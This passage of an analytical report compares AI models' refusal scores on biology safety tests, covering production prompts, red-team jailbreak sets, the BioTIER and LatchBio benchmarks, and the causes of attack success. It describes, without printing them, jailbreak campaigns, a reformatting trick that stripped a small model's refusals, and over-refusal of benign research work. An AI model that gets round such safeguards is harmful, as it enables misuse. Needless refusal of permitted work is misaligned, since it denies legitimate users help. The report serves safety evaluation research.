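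The same card contains an attack figure far below either test result. Red-teamers using a platform run by Gray Swan, a company that develops red-teaming tools, made 28,367 attempts against GPT-5 Thinking and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of 0.98 per cent. The gap between this rate and the production score of 4.3 per cent unsafe does not show that the model was safer under attack than in ordinary use, because the platform's denominator includes every failed attempt, whereas the fixed test consists of prompts that OpenAI had already picked out as challenging. An attack success rate can be compared with an unsafe share only if both count attempts in the same way.

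### Biology scores by severity instead of source

The cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 pool synthetic, red-team and production prompts and sort the biology scores by severity. Higher is better in every column below, including the one for needless refusals of benign prompts.

| Model | Severe | Dual use | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.848 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.696 |
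| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 0.943 | 0.911 | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.950 | 0.911 | 0.978 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (July) | 0.946 | 0.926 | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.954 | 0.945 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 0.937 | 0.928 | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.978 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.964 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.985 | 0.962 | 0.958 |

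Models that appear in more than one of these cards have identical scores in each, so the rows can reasonably share a table. The scores show a trade-off within the GPT-6 family. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, has the highest dual-use score in the table but refuses 3.6 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 2.2 per cent for Astra. The July models moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI acknowledged that safety fell slightly from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, while needless refusals fell meaningfully.

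The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol improved on both dual-use and severe prompts. The share of unsafe responses to severe prompts fell from 5.7 to 4.6 per cent. OpenAI describes the new version as on par with the old. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting used in deployment, so the July and August scores are directly comparable only if the July tests used the same setting.

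A prompt's severity does not indicate its source, because a real user may make a severe request in plain words and a red-teamer may disguise a dual-use one. Severe prompts are also not consistently harder or easier for models to handle safely. GPT-5.2 Thinking did worse on severe prompts than on dual-use ones, but every later model in the table did better on the severe ones.

OpenAI does report results by source for cybersecurity. It gives each model an average score on production chats, on synthetic tasks in which the model uses software tools, and on semi-synthetic versions of such tasks. Astra scored 0.970, 0.992 and 0.997 respectively. All six models in the table scored lowest on the production chats, so prompts from real users are not always the easiest. The comparison is imperfect because the production material is chat, while the other two sets involve taking actions.

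### A much larger gap on prompts chosen to defeat earlier models

For the biology prompts in the Astra card's fixed attack set, OpenAI reports the share of attacks in which the model declined to give unsafe help. The table below shows these results beside the pooled scores for the nearest severity class.

| Model | Severe, pooled set | Severe, attack set | Dual use, pooled set | High risk, attack set |
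|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 12.1% | 92.6% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 10.3% | 91.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 98.2% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8% | 81.3% | 98.0% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.5% | 73.0% | 96.2% | 73.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on severe prompts differ by 84 points, compared with 9.0 points for ChatGPT agent on the 2025 tests. The two pairs of tests are not equivalent. The pooled set already contains some red-team prompts, the prompts in the two sets differ, and "high risk" may not cover exactly the same requests as "dual use". Most importantly, the attackers targeted earlier models, so low scores for those models are expected. OpenAI cautions that the results do not represent performance on real traffic. They show that people can produce many attacks that defeat GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time, but they do not measure how often a user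 would find one. In SecureBio's BioTIER test, a safeguarded version of the same model refused 66.2 per cent of the requests it was meant to refuse.

The GPT-6 rows are more informative because the attackers had been targeting older models. On the pooled set, the three GPT-6 models score within two points of one another in both classes. On severe attacks, their scores range over 25 points, from 73.0 to 98.2 per cent. Sampling error cannot explain that spread, since OpenAI gives 95 per cent intervals of 96.8 to 99.5 for Astra and 77.0 to 84.9 for GPT-6 Sol. The width of these intervals implies roughly 400 prompts in each biology category. Sol gave unsafe help in about one in five severe attacks and Astra in about one in fifty, a difference that does not appear in their pooled scores on severe prompts.

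Astra is also the only model in the table whose two scores nearly match. It scored 0.3 points higher on high-risk attacks than on the pooled dual-use prompts, a difference well within the margin of error. Its results show that a model can avoid a large gap between attack and production prompts, at least for the kinds of attack that developers have learned to generate and train against.

### Holding the topic fixed

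Attack prompts can also be the easier test. In OpenAI's general safety tests, ChatGPT agent scored 1.000 on standard requests for help with non-violent wrongdoing, 0.987 when testers inserted known jailbreaks into similar prompts, and 0.826 on the Production Benchmarks. The older o3 model showed the same pattern, scoring 0.986 with the jailbreaks and 0.739 on the production cases. Both models already resisted these jailbreaks almost perfectly, while OpenAI had designed the production set to be difficult. The size and direction of the gap therefore depend on how hard each set is.

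The drop from 1.000 to 0.987 is easier to interpret than the gap between the two biology sets, because the jailbreak test starts from the same kind of request and adds an attack. The biology sets differ in authors, wording and probably topics, so the nine-point difference for ChatGPT agent combines the effect of the attacks with the effect of the sets' other differences. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, avoids this problem in its Grok 4 model card by running the same queries with and without an added attack.

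A paired test of this kind also makes better use of the prompts. Suppose that a model answers 200 dangerous queries twice, once as written and once with an attack added. It gives unsafe answers to four queries both times, to 20 only when the attack is present, and to two only when it is absent. If *b* is the number of queries that fail only with the attack and *c* the number that fail only without it, then:

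difference = (*b* − *c*) / *N* = (20 − 2) / 200 = 9 points

The unsafe shares are 12 and 3 per cent, close to those of ChatGPT agent. The margin of error on the 9-point gap is 4.4 points, instead of the 5.1 that two separate sets of 200 would give, because the four queries that get unsafe answers in both runs do not add to the uncertainty. The attack is also the only planned difference between the runs. The result would still apply only to the attack the testers added, and a stronger attack could produce a much larger gap on the same 200 queries.

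## Why the same model fails more often on attack prompts

ChatGPT agent gave unsafe answers to 3.1 per cent of the filtered production prompts and 12.1 per cent of the red-team prompts. The model was the same in both tests, so unless the gap is due to chance, something about the red-team prompts made them harder. Six causes are plausible, and several may operate at once. OpenAI's published biology results don't isolate any of them, but each would have effects that testers could check.

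| Possible cause | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Testers choose prompts that earlier models failed | New, unselected prompts by the same writers produce an equally large gap |
| Attackers keep the attempts that work | A test that also includes their failed attempts produces an equally large gap |
| Attack prompts sit closer to the policy boundary | Attacks succeed just as often when they seek plainly forbidden help |
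| Refusals respond to wording or format more than to purpose | Rewording or reformatting a request leaves the refusal rate unchanged |
| Long conversations weaken refusals | A request gets the same answer early and late in a conversation |
| Training prompts resemble traffic more than attacks | Training on many more attacks leaves the gap unchanged |

### Prompts that have already worked once

Suppose testers try 1,000 prompts on a model and keep the 100 that draw unsafe answers. Models usually answer with some randomness, so how many of those 100 the model fails on a second run depends on how much chance contributed to the first failures. If every prompt had the same 10 per cent chance of drawing an unsafe answer, the model would fail about ten of the 100, the same rate as on the full set. If failure depended only on the prompt, the model would fail all 100 again. A different model will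 tend to do better than the original on these prompts, even if it has just as many weaknesses, because the testers selected them for the original's failures.

OpenAI often selects test material in this way. It built the Production Benchmarks around cases its existing models handled badly, and it tested ChatGPT agent's output monitor partly on successful jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. However, the gap in the 2025 biology comparison is between two selected sets, since OpenAI describes the production set as "heavily filtered" as well.

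Attackers also filter their own attempts before the testers see them. The specialists who attacked ChatGPT agent made a submission whenever they believed that their conversations, taken together, were unsafe, and they had little reason to submit failed attempts. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned the campaign's material into test prompts, but the attackers' filtering seems to have been loose. Only 16 of all the campaign's submissions exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds, so at least 94 of the specialists' 110 fell short. The release candidate then answered 87.9 per cent of the test prompts safely, so most of them did not reliably defeat it. The older o4-mini did even worse on prompts developed against the agent, so the attacks exploited a weakness that both models shared.

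Selection was much stronger in the fixed attack set that OpenAI compiled for GPT-6 Astra. The attackers had to defeat earlier GPT models, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe answers to only 10.3 per cent of the severe attacks. Persistent attackers can build a similar collection without much luck. OpenAI reports that sustained expert attacks on GPT-5.5 produced failures in the model's own biology safeguards. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent six hours developing an attack that made GPT-5.5 fail on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. An attacker with a general method can generate successful prompts at will, so a model's failures on those prompts no longer result from selecting lucky attempts.

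### Requests closer to the policy boundary

Attack prompts may also ask for help that is less obviously forbidden. High-risk and low-risk dual-use content can differ only in detail, so a barely permitted request can lead the model to give a forbidden answer. The red-teamers could seek either weaponization help or actionable dual-use information, so they could write requests near the boundary between permitted and forbidden content. But OpenAI also describes the production prompts as borderline and high-risk, and doesn't report which set was closer to that boundary on average.

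Results by severity provide an indirect check on this explanation. If prompts near the boundary are harder, models should do better on severe prompts than on dual-use ones. On OpenAI's pooled biology set, every model in the published comparisons from GPT-5.4 Thinking onwards has done so. The pattern is weaker under deliberate attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on severe attacks than on high-risk ones, but the newer GPT-6 Sol did worse on the severe ones. Closeness to the boundary may explain some failures on ordinary dual-use requests, but not why GPT-5.6 Sol failed on nine in ten attacks that sought severe help.

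### A threshold model of the gap

A simple statistical model shows how small a change in the prompts could produce the 2025 gap. Suppose that the language model assigns each prompt a perceived hazard, *h*, and declines when *h* exceeds a fixed cut-off, *c*. Here "declines" covers both a refusal and a safe, high-level answer. Within a prompt set, *h* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation 1. The share of safe answers is then:

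safe share = Φ(*μ* − *c*)

Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, converts a distance in standard deviations into a share. If the mean hazard of the production prompts is 1.87 standard deviations above the cut-off, the safe share is Φ(1.87), or 0.969. If the mean for the attack prompts is 1.17 standard deviations above it, the safe share is Φ(1.17), or 0.879. These shares match ChatGPT agent's two scores, so a shift of 0.7 standard deviations in the prompts' mean hazard is enough to produce the gap with the same model and cut-off.

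The calculation assumes that hazard lies on a single scale, that it varies equally in both sets, and that the language model should decline every prompt in them and gives an unsafe answer whenever it doesn't. It also can't prove that a shift occurred, because two adjustable means will fit any two scores. Other assumptions work equally well. The attack prompts could have the same mean hazard as the production prompts but a standard deviation of 1.6 instead of 1. Or the attack set could consist mostly of prompts no harder than the production ones, with 9.3 per cent that always succeed:

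(1 − 0.093) × 0.969 = 0.879

Testers could check for such a mixture by running every prompt many times. If there is one, a few prompts would fail on every run and the rest would behave like production prompts. A real shift in perceived hazard would still be ambiguous, because a request can seem less hazardous when it is milder or when the attacker has disguised it.

The threshold model predicts that, if the shift comes from the prompts, every language model given the same two tests should show the same shift. The published scores convert to shifts of 0.54 for o4-mini and 0.70 for ChatGPT agent, but 0.33 for o3, 0.31 for GPT-5 Thinking and 0.33 for GPT-5 Thinking mini. The three similar values come from the same system card and the two higher ones from an earlier card, so a change in the grader may have contributed to the difference. The difference could also be due to chance. If the two sets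 yielded about 140 and 500 answers, as the rounding of the scores suggests, the margin of error on ChatGPT agent's shift is about 0.35 in either direction. The results are therefore compatible with a common shift but don't establish one.

### Why a lower cut-off costs useful answers

A developer can raise the attack score by lowering the cut-off, so that the model declines requests with lower perceived hazard. But harmless biology prompts also vary in perceived hazard, and some will now exceed the cut-off. The table below adds an invented set of harmless prompts whose mean perceived hazard is 2.0 standard deviations below the original cut-off.

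| Cut-off lowered by | Unsafe, production | Unsafe, attack | Difference (points) | Ratio | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 12.1% | 9.0 | 3.9 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 4.7% | 3.9 | 5.3 | 6.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.5% | 3.1% | 2.6 | 6.0 | 9.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.3 | 7.3 | 15.9% |

Lowering the cut-off by 0.7 brings the unsafe share on attack prompts down to the original production level, but the model then refuses about four times as many benign prompts. As the cut-off falls, the difference between the unsafe shares on attack and production prompts shrinks and the ratio between them grows, although the shift in the prompts stays at 0.7. The published scores changed in the same way from o4-mini to ChatGPT agent.

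OpenAI's later biology scores can be converted to the same scale. The separation in the last column is the number of standard deviations between the mean perceived hazards of severe and benign prompts.

| Model | Severe mean above cut-off | Benign mean below cut-off | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.28 | 1.03 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.76 | 0.51 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.73 | 1.39 | 3.1 |
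| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 1.58 | 2.29 | 3.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.88 | 2.01 | 4.9 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the severe and benign figures moved by about half a standard deviation in opposite directions and the separation stayed the same, which is what a lower cut-off for refusing would produce. GPT-5.4 was safer because it refused more requests of both kinds. From GPT-5.5 onwards, the models became better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. OpenAI says it added training data for GPT-5.6 where earlier models had been weak, both on requests they should refuse and on requests they should answer. The conversion is approximate because the two scores don't measure quite the same decision: a safe, high-level answer passes the safety test without counting as a refusal. Astra's severe figure is especially uncertain because the model failed so few prompts.

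Greater caution alone couldn't close the much larger gap on Astra's fixed attack set. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 10.3 per cent implies that the mean perceived hazard of severe attacks is 1.26 standard deviations below the cut-off. If OpenAI lowered the cut-off by about 2.5 standard deviations, the score would rise to 90 per cent, but Sol would also refuse roughly 60 per cent of benign biology prompts. Astra scored 98.2 per cent on the same attacks while refusing 2.2 per cent of benign prompts. If the threshold model is even roughly right, Astra must detect hazards in those attacks that Sol missed.

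OpenAI intends Astra's optional stricter boundary for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so the extra refusals from a lower cut-off don't affect everyone who asks about biology.

### Refusals that follow wording more than purpose

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may learn to refuse based on the words that usually appear in them. An attacker who avoids those words could then get an answer to an equally dangerous request. Researchers have studied this mainly through the opposite error, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

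Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that a harmful request contains many harmless parts. For example, a user who asks for help faking a customer's video testimonial is also asking for help making a video. If the training data pairs the whole request with a refusal, the model may learn to refuse requests about making videos.

To test this, researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from harmful training requests but keep everything else. They checked that GPT-4o would answer the resulting harmless requests, then had it reword them in three steps, each less like the original. They took a version of Llama 3 whose refusal training had been removed and trained it either on refusals alone or on a mix of refusals and ordinary instructions, with refusals given one-fifth of the weight. The table shows how often the model refused the harmless requests.

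| Version of the harmless request | Before training | Refusals only | Refusals and ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% |
| Some details dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Reduced to a general request | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

With mixed training, the refusal rate fell by 26 points as the wording moved away from the training examples, even though every version was harmless. The rate fell similarly, from 66.9 to 31.7 per cent, for a Llama 2 model trained by a related method. Xue and colleagues also compared a separate set of harmless test prompts with the requests from which GPT-4o had removed the harmful intent. In Llama 2's internal representation, the test prompts that the model refused were closer to those requests than the ones it answered were.

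The form of the refusals in the training data also affects false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates training responses into the statement that refuses and the explanation that follows it. The refusal statement contributes significantly to false refusals, and formulaic openings can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues even when they contain no explicit refusal.

Both studies support the idea that refusal training can teach models to rely on surface cues, but they measure needless refusals, not successful attacks. Xue and colleagues used models with seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. They also identified refusals by keywords such as "Sorry", which would miss many of the safe, high-level answers that newer models give.

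There is some evidence that deployed systems refuse requests based on their topic. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from the biology software company LatchBio, tested AI agents on routine research tasks and on tasks constructed to represent threats. Across models, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the constructed threats. However, most of the refusals came from the developers' interfaces rather than the models. GPT-5.5's interface alone blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence of how refusal training affects a model.

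GPT-5.6 Sol's over-refusal rate also counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that the model reacts only to alarming vocabulary. Such a model could not answer almost 99 per cent of benign biology prompts and still handle 94 per cent of severe ones safely. Sol evidently distinguishes benign from severe prompts well when people ask in familiar ways, but its failures on the fixed attack set suggest that it doesn't do so for every form of request.

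### What BioRefusalAudit found about chat formatting

The largest effect of format comes from a small biology study, *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026). Chat models receive each conversation with special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. DeLeeuw sent the same 75 prompts to Gemma 4 E2B-IT, a small open model from Google, with and without these markers. The model refused 65 prompts with the markers and none without them.

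The 65 refusals aren't evidence of good judgement either. The set contained 23 benign biology prompts, 30 dual-use prompts and 22 that DeLeeuw classed as hazard-adjacent. The last two groups total 52 prompts, so the model must have refused at least 13 benign ones. DeLeeuw wrote all the prompts to be suitable for a university biology lecture, so many of the other refusals may also have been needless.

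The number of refusals also varied with the limit on answer length. With a limit of 80 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), the model refused nothing. In a separate run with a 150-token limit, it refused 16 of the 75 prompts, and DeLeeuw doesn't reconcile that figure with the 65. A very short limit may cut off an answer before a refusal becomes clear, so it could change how the answer is labelled as well as how the model behaves.

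Four other small models took the same test, with very different results.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Hazard-adjacent prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B-IT | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 83% | 95% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 87% | 95% |

Gemma 2 gave hedged answers to all 22 of the original hazard-adjacent prompts. Many of the original prompts were labels for a type of request rather than natural questions. When DeLeeuw replaced them with explicit questions, the model refused 67 of 100 hazard-adjacent prompts and 16 of 100 benign ones. Internal signals associated with refusal were active on 82 of the 100 benign prompts even as the model answered, so they may respond to biology in general rather than to danger. DeLeeuw selected those signals statistically and found that many of the strongest respond to generic technical vocabulary.

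One researcher did the project over a hackathon weekend, mostly on consumer hardware. The event's judges reviewed it, but no journal has peer-reviewed it. The formatting result is probably too large to be sampling error, but it comes from a single model, and the five models behaved too differently for any one of them to represent language models in general.

The result may also not carry over to large deployed models, for practical reasons. A service such as ChatGPT adds the formatting itself, so ordinary users can't remove it, but the finding is directly relevant to open models, where whoever runs the model controls the formatting. Without the formatting, a model may stop behaving like an assistant and simply continue the text, in which case the lost refusals are part of a wider change. Missing formatting is unlikely to explain ChatGPT agent's nine-point gap, because OpenAI presumably used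 the same formatting for both sets of prompts. The study is stronger evidence that testers need to reproduce the deployed product's format and answer length than it is that large models lose their safeguards in the same way.

### Long conversations

A dangerous request can be harder to recognise when a user spreads it over many turns than when it appears in a single message. The length of attacks is a plausible reason why the model fails more often on attack prompts, because the specialists who attacked ChatGPT agent could submit several conversations to be assessed together. OpenAI's threat model also assumes that someone trying to cause severe harm would have to keep probing a model for weeks or months.

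OpenAI doesn't break down its biology scores by conversation length, so we can't tell from them whether refusals weaken as a conversation gets longer. In its general safety tests, most conversations in the Production Benchmarks already have several turns, so length doesn't reliably distinguish attack prompts from production prompts. OpenAI says that Astra is much more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", but that comparison is between two different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length.

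Scoring can make long conversations look worse even if the model behaves no differently. OpenAI's standard tests grade only the last answer, but its tests using simulated mental health conversations grade every answer. Results from such simulations can also differ from those in real use. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in adversarial simulations of self-harm conversations, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm answers when it tried the model with real users. A fair test of how conversation length affects refusals in biology would place the same request at the start of some conversations and after many harmless turns in others, and grade only the answer to that request.

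### Training data that does not cover the attacks

A model may also fail on attacks because it saw too few prompts like them in training. Xue and colleagues provide controlled evidence that resemblance to training prompts matters, although this evidence is again about needless refusals. They compared two sources of harmless training examples for the uncensored Llama 3 model, one with about 22,000 general instructions and the other with just 248 harmless requests made from the harmful training examples.

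| Harmless training examples | Maths problems refused | Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before safety training) | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 general instructions | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched requests | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The 248 matched examples reduced needless refusals far more than the 22,000 general ones, but the share of harmful requests that went unrefused rose from 1.4 to 8.0 per cent. A model that refuses 96 per cent of maths problems is much cruder than any commercial system, so the effect won't be the same size in commercial systems. The result still shows that how closely training data resembles the test prompts can matter more than how much data there is.

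OpenAI uses a mixture of production, synthetic and semi-synthetic training data, which doesn't fit the simplest version of this explanation, that a model is trained only on ordinary traffic. OpenAI also trained the GPT-5.6 models to resist jailbreaks, though it doesn't publish the share of each kind of data. Sol still failed about nine in ten of the attacks in the fixed set. If training data is the cause, it is more likely that the data lacked some kinds of attack than that it contained no attacks.

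Astra's results support that version. OpenAI attributes Astra's greater robustness to new safety training techniques and says it retests the model on jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. Retesting on known attacks could raise a score without making the model safer against new ones, but half of the fixed set came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Assuming the severe biology attacks were also split evenly, Astra would have responded safely to about 96 per cent of those from the unfamiliar attacker even if all its failures in that category had been on them. Astra differs from Sol in more than its safety training, so a cleaner test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained on attacks and one not, using attackers new to both.

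## What independent biology tests find

OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote the policy and set up the grading for nearly all the biology scores so far. Two outside organisations, SecureBio and LatchBio, have published tests with prompts from their own experts, and both tests include legitimate and dangerous requests. On SecureBio's test, GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than expected from OpenAI's figures.

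### How SecureBio built BioTIER

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 542 prompts in three tiers, with a policy on who should get an answer to each.

| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of topics with the highest risk | Nobody, apart from vetted specialists who test safeguards |
| Biomedical dual use | 149 | Research knowledge with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers, but not the general public |
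| Related biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

SecureBio scores the first two tiers together because a publicly available model should decline all 398 of those prompts. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand, and reviewers had to agree on each prompt over three rounds. The writers varied the length, tone and directness, and sometimes left the organism unnamed, so that a model couldn't score well just by reacting to alarming words. The benign prompts include 60 that are close to the policy boundary, such as questions about the history of biological weapons or the principles of laboratory safety.

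Each prompt is a single message with no jailbreak, so the dangerous prompts test how a model responds to a direct request for forbidden help. They aren't production prompts either, because no user sent them.

The researchers ran each model ten times on every prompt. They recorded a refusal if the developer's interface reported that a filter had been triggered. Otherwise, three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic voted on whether the answer contained the specific substance requested. The researchers counted a partial answer with warnings as an answer, but general background in place of the requested detail as a refusal. BioTIER's refusal rate therefore includes what OpenAI calls safe completions. The three graders agreed on about 96 per cent of the answers they labelled.

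The score reflects whatever safeguards the developer applied to the tested interface at the time, including filters. It doesn't measure whether an answer was accurate or would have helped anyone do harm.

### Results from 52 models

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers on 398 prompts. Refusal rates ranged from 5.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight Claude configurations exceeded 90 per cent. Among models whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B had the highest refusal rate, at 47.1 per cent.

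Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the benign prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most cautious models, including Sonnet 4.6 at 76.3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 at 78.7 per cent. The benign prompts they refused were mostly near the boundary, so they still answered most questions about ordinary biology. Anthropic's models were also more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

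One theme in the highest-risk tier accounted for 42 to 45 per cent of the prompts that the four most cautious models answered but should have refused. SecureBio withholds the theme's name for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on this theme. A single overall score would not have shown this weakness, and a developer whose own test left out the theme would have had no reason to look for it.

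### Scores that changed within weeks

On 2 July 2026 the researchers retested four models with the same prompts and grading. Three of the scores had changed substantially since May.

| Model | Refused in May | Refused on 2 July | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 |

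SecureBio writes in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that scores "change from one day to the next" and infers that developers are modifying their system-level safeguards. The published comparison has only two runs per model, weeks apart, so it can't show whether a score changed overnight or gradually.

The inference about safeguards is stronger, at least for Gemini. In May, none of Gemini's refusals came from Google's interface, but by July almost all of them did, so Google had evidently added or activated a filter. The balance between filter and model refusals also shifted for the other two models whose scores changed. A filter change may explain their lower scores, but the developers could also have updated the models themselves.

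Chance can't explain changes this large. With ten answers to each of 398 prompts, random variation between runs would move a comparison by only about two points. A change in the graders is also unlikely, because all four models' scores on the benign prompts changed by no more than about two points. Gemini's improvement therefore came with almost no increase in needless refusals on this set.

### Why SecureBio and OpenAI disagree about GPT-5.6 Sol

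SecureBio ran BioTIER on GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI released the model to a limited group of organisations on 26 June 2026. Sol refused 66 per cent of the high-risk prompts and answered 99 per cent of the safe ones. The table compares these results, and those of two earlier models, with OpenAI's own scores. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | OpenAI, severe | OpenAI, dual use | BioTIER, dangerous | OpenAI, benign | BioTIER, benign |
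|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 73.3% | 69.6% | About 98% or more |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 67.2% (May), 52.3% (July) | 91.7% | About 98% or more |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 66% | 98.9% | 99% |

SecureBio doesn't say whether Sol's "high-risk prompts" include the dual-use tier. They probably do, because the scores above 90 per cent that it gives for the best models match the published results for all 398 prompts. If Sol had performed on BioTIER's two dangerous tiers as well as it did on OpenAI's severe and dual-use prompts, its score would have been:

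(249 × 0.943 + 149 × 0.911) / 398 = 0.931

The actual score was about 27 points lower. If the 398 prompts are treated as a sample of all such requests, the margin of error is about five points, so chance could explain only a small part of the gap.

The difference in safeguards probably doesn't explain any of the gap between OpenAI's scores and the 66 per cent on BioTIER. Unlike OpenAI's scores, BioTIER also counts blocks by filters. SecureBio doesn't say whether the filters that OpenAI had switched off for the capability tests were back on when it ran BioTIER. Filters can only add refusals, so if they were on, the model alone would have scored 66 per cent or less. Safeguards could have lowered the score only if SecureBio's account had more permissive settings than an ordinary user's.

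The metrics are also more similar than their names suggest, because both count safe, high-level answers as successes. Grading errors could still matter. BioTIER's graders disagreed on about 4 per cent of answers, and Marshall and colleagues report a similar level of agreement between people and models. If every disagreement had produced an error against Sol, grading would explain about four points. The error rate for Sol could be higher, because the 4 per cent is an average across many models and the partial answers that OpenAI trains its models to give may be harder to grade.

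After allowing for chance and grading, about 18 points remain, which must come from differences in the policy boundary or the prompts. The two organisations draw the boundary in different places. BioTIER's grader checks whether the answer contains the substance of what was requested, while OpenAI's checks whether the answer breaks OpenAI's policy. BioTIER's dual-use tier includes seven prompts about biosafety paperwork and nine about animal models of disease, and neither group clearly fits OpenAI's definition of high-risk dual use. If Sol answered all 16, those prompts alone would lower its score by four points.

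SecureBio's summary doesn't break down Sol's results by tier, so disagreement over the boundary could in principle explain nearly all of its failures. Sol's score of 66 per cent means that it answered the equivalent of about 135 prompts, and the dual-use tier, where a developer might reasonably disagree with SecureBio, contains 149. This explanation is unlikely, however, because most of the tested models failed on a whole theme in the highest tier.

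The prompts probably matter a lot too. OpenAI keeps its synthetic test prompts out of training, but they may still resemble its training prompts if it generated both the same way. SecureBio's writers had no reason to imitate either set.

Benign scores can depend heavily on the prompts. GPT-5.4 answered only 69.6 per cent of OpenAI's benign prompts but about 98 per cent or more of SecureBio's. OpenAI's test is therefore the harsher of the two on needless refusals, even though it is more lenient on dangerous requests. Its benign prompts cover harmless work in advanced biology, while SecureBio's tend to be shorter and more conceptual.

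SecureBio and OpenAI could separate the effect of the policy boundary from that of the prompts by running OpenAI's grader on the BioTIER answers that SecureBio marked as failures. If the grader passed most of them, the boundary would be the main cause of their different results. If it failed them, OpenAI's prompts would be leaving out requests that its model handles badly by OpenAI's own standard.

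OpenAI's 2025 biology tests and BioTIER also rank GPT-5 and its mini version in opposite orders. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 Thinking mini scored slightly higher than the full-size GPT-5 Thinking. On BioTIER, GPT-5 mini refused 46.9 per cent of the dangerous prompts and GPT-5 refused 73.4 per cent. Some of the difference on BioTIER may come from filters, which a developer can apply to its larger models only.

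SecureBio's 66 per cent result is for the version of Sol available around the launch. OpenAI released an updated version in August with a better dual-use score on OpenAI's own test, so the BioTIER result may have changed too.

### LatchBio's test of agents on disguised hazards

A BioTIER prompt states what the user wants. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at LatchBio and American Wetware, covers a harder case, in which the request looks ordinary and the danger is hidden in an attached file. It tests AI agents, which can open files, run analyses and use other tools.

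Fourteen specialists wrote the 107 tasks. The 61 routine tasks come from analyses in published research, and many contain words such as "pathogen" that could trigger a simple filter. The other 46, which the researchers call Red-Team tasks, are fictional projects with little research value. An agent usually can't spot the hazard without analysing the attached data, for example by working out what an unlabelled sequence encodes.

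The team tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects a model to its files and tools, and ran each one three times on every task. Refusal rates in LatchBio's tests ranged from 7 to 74 per cent for legitimate routine work and from 1 to 62 per cent for disguised hazards, with Claude Opus models at the top of both ranges. Nearly every combination refused the routine work more often than the disguised hazards, and the gap widened from the lowest biosafety level to the third of four.

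Filters accounted for most of the refusals. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 per cent of routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4 per cent, or about one in 15 of the tasks that reached it.

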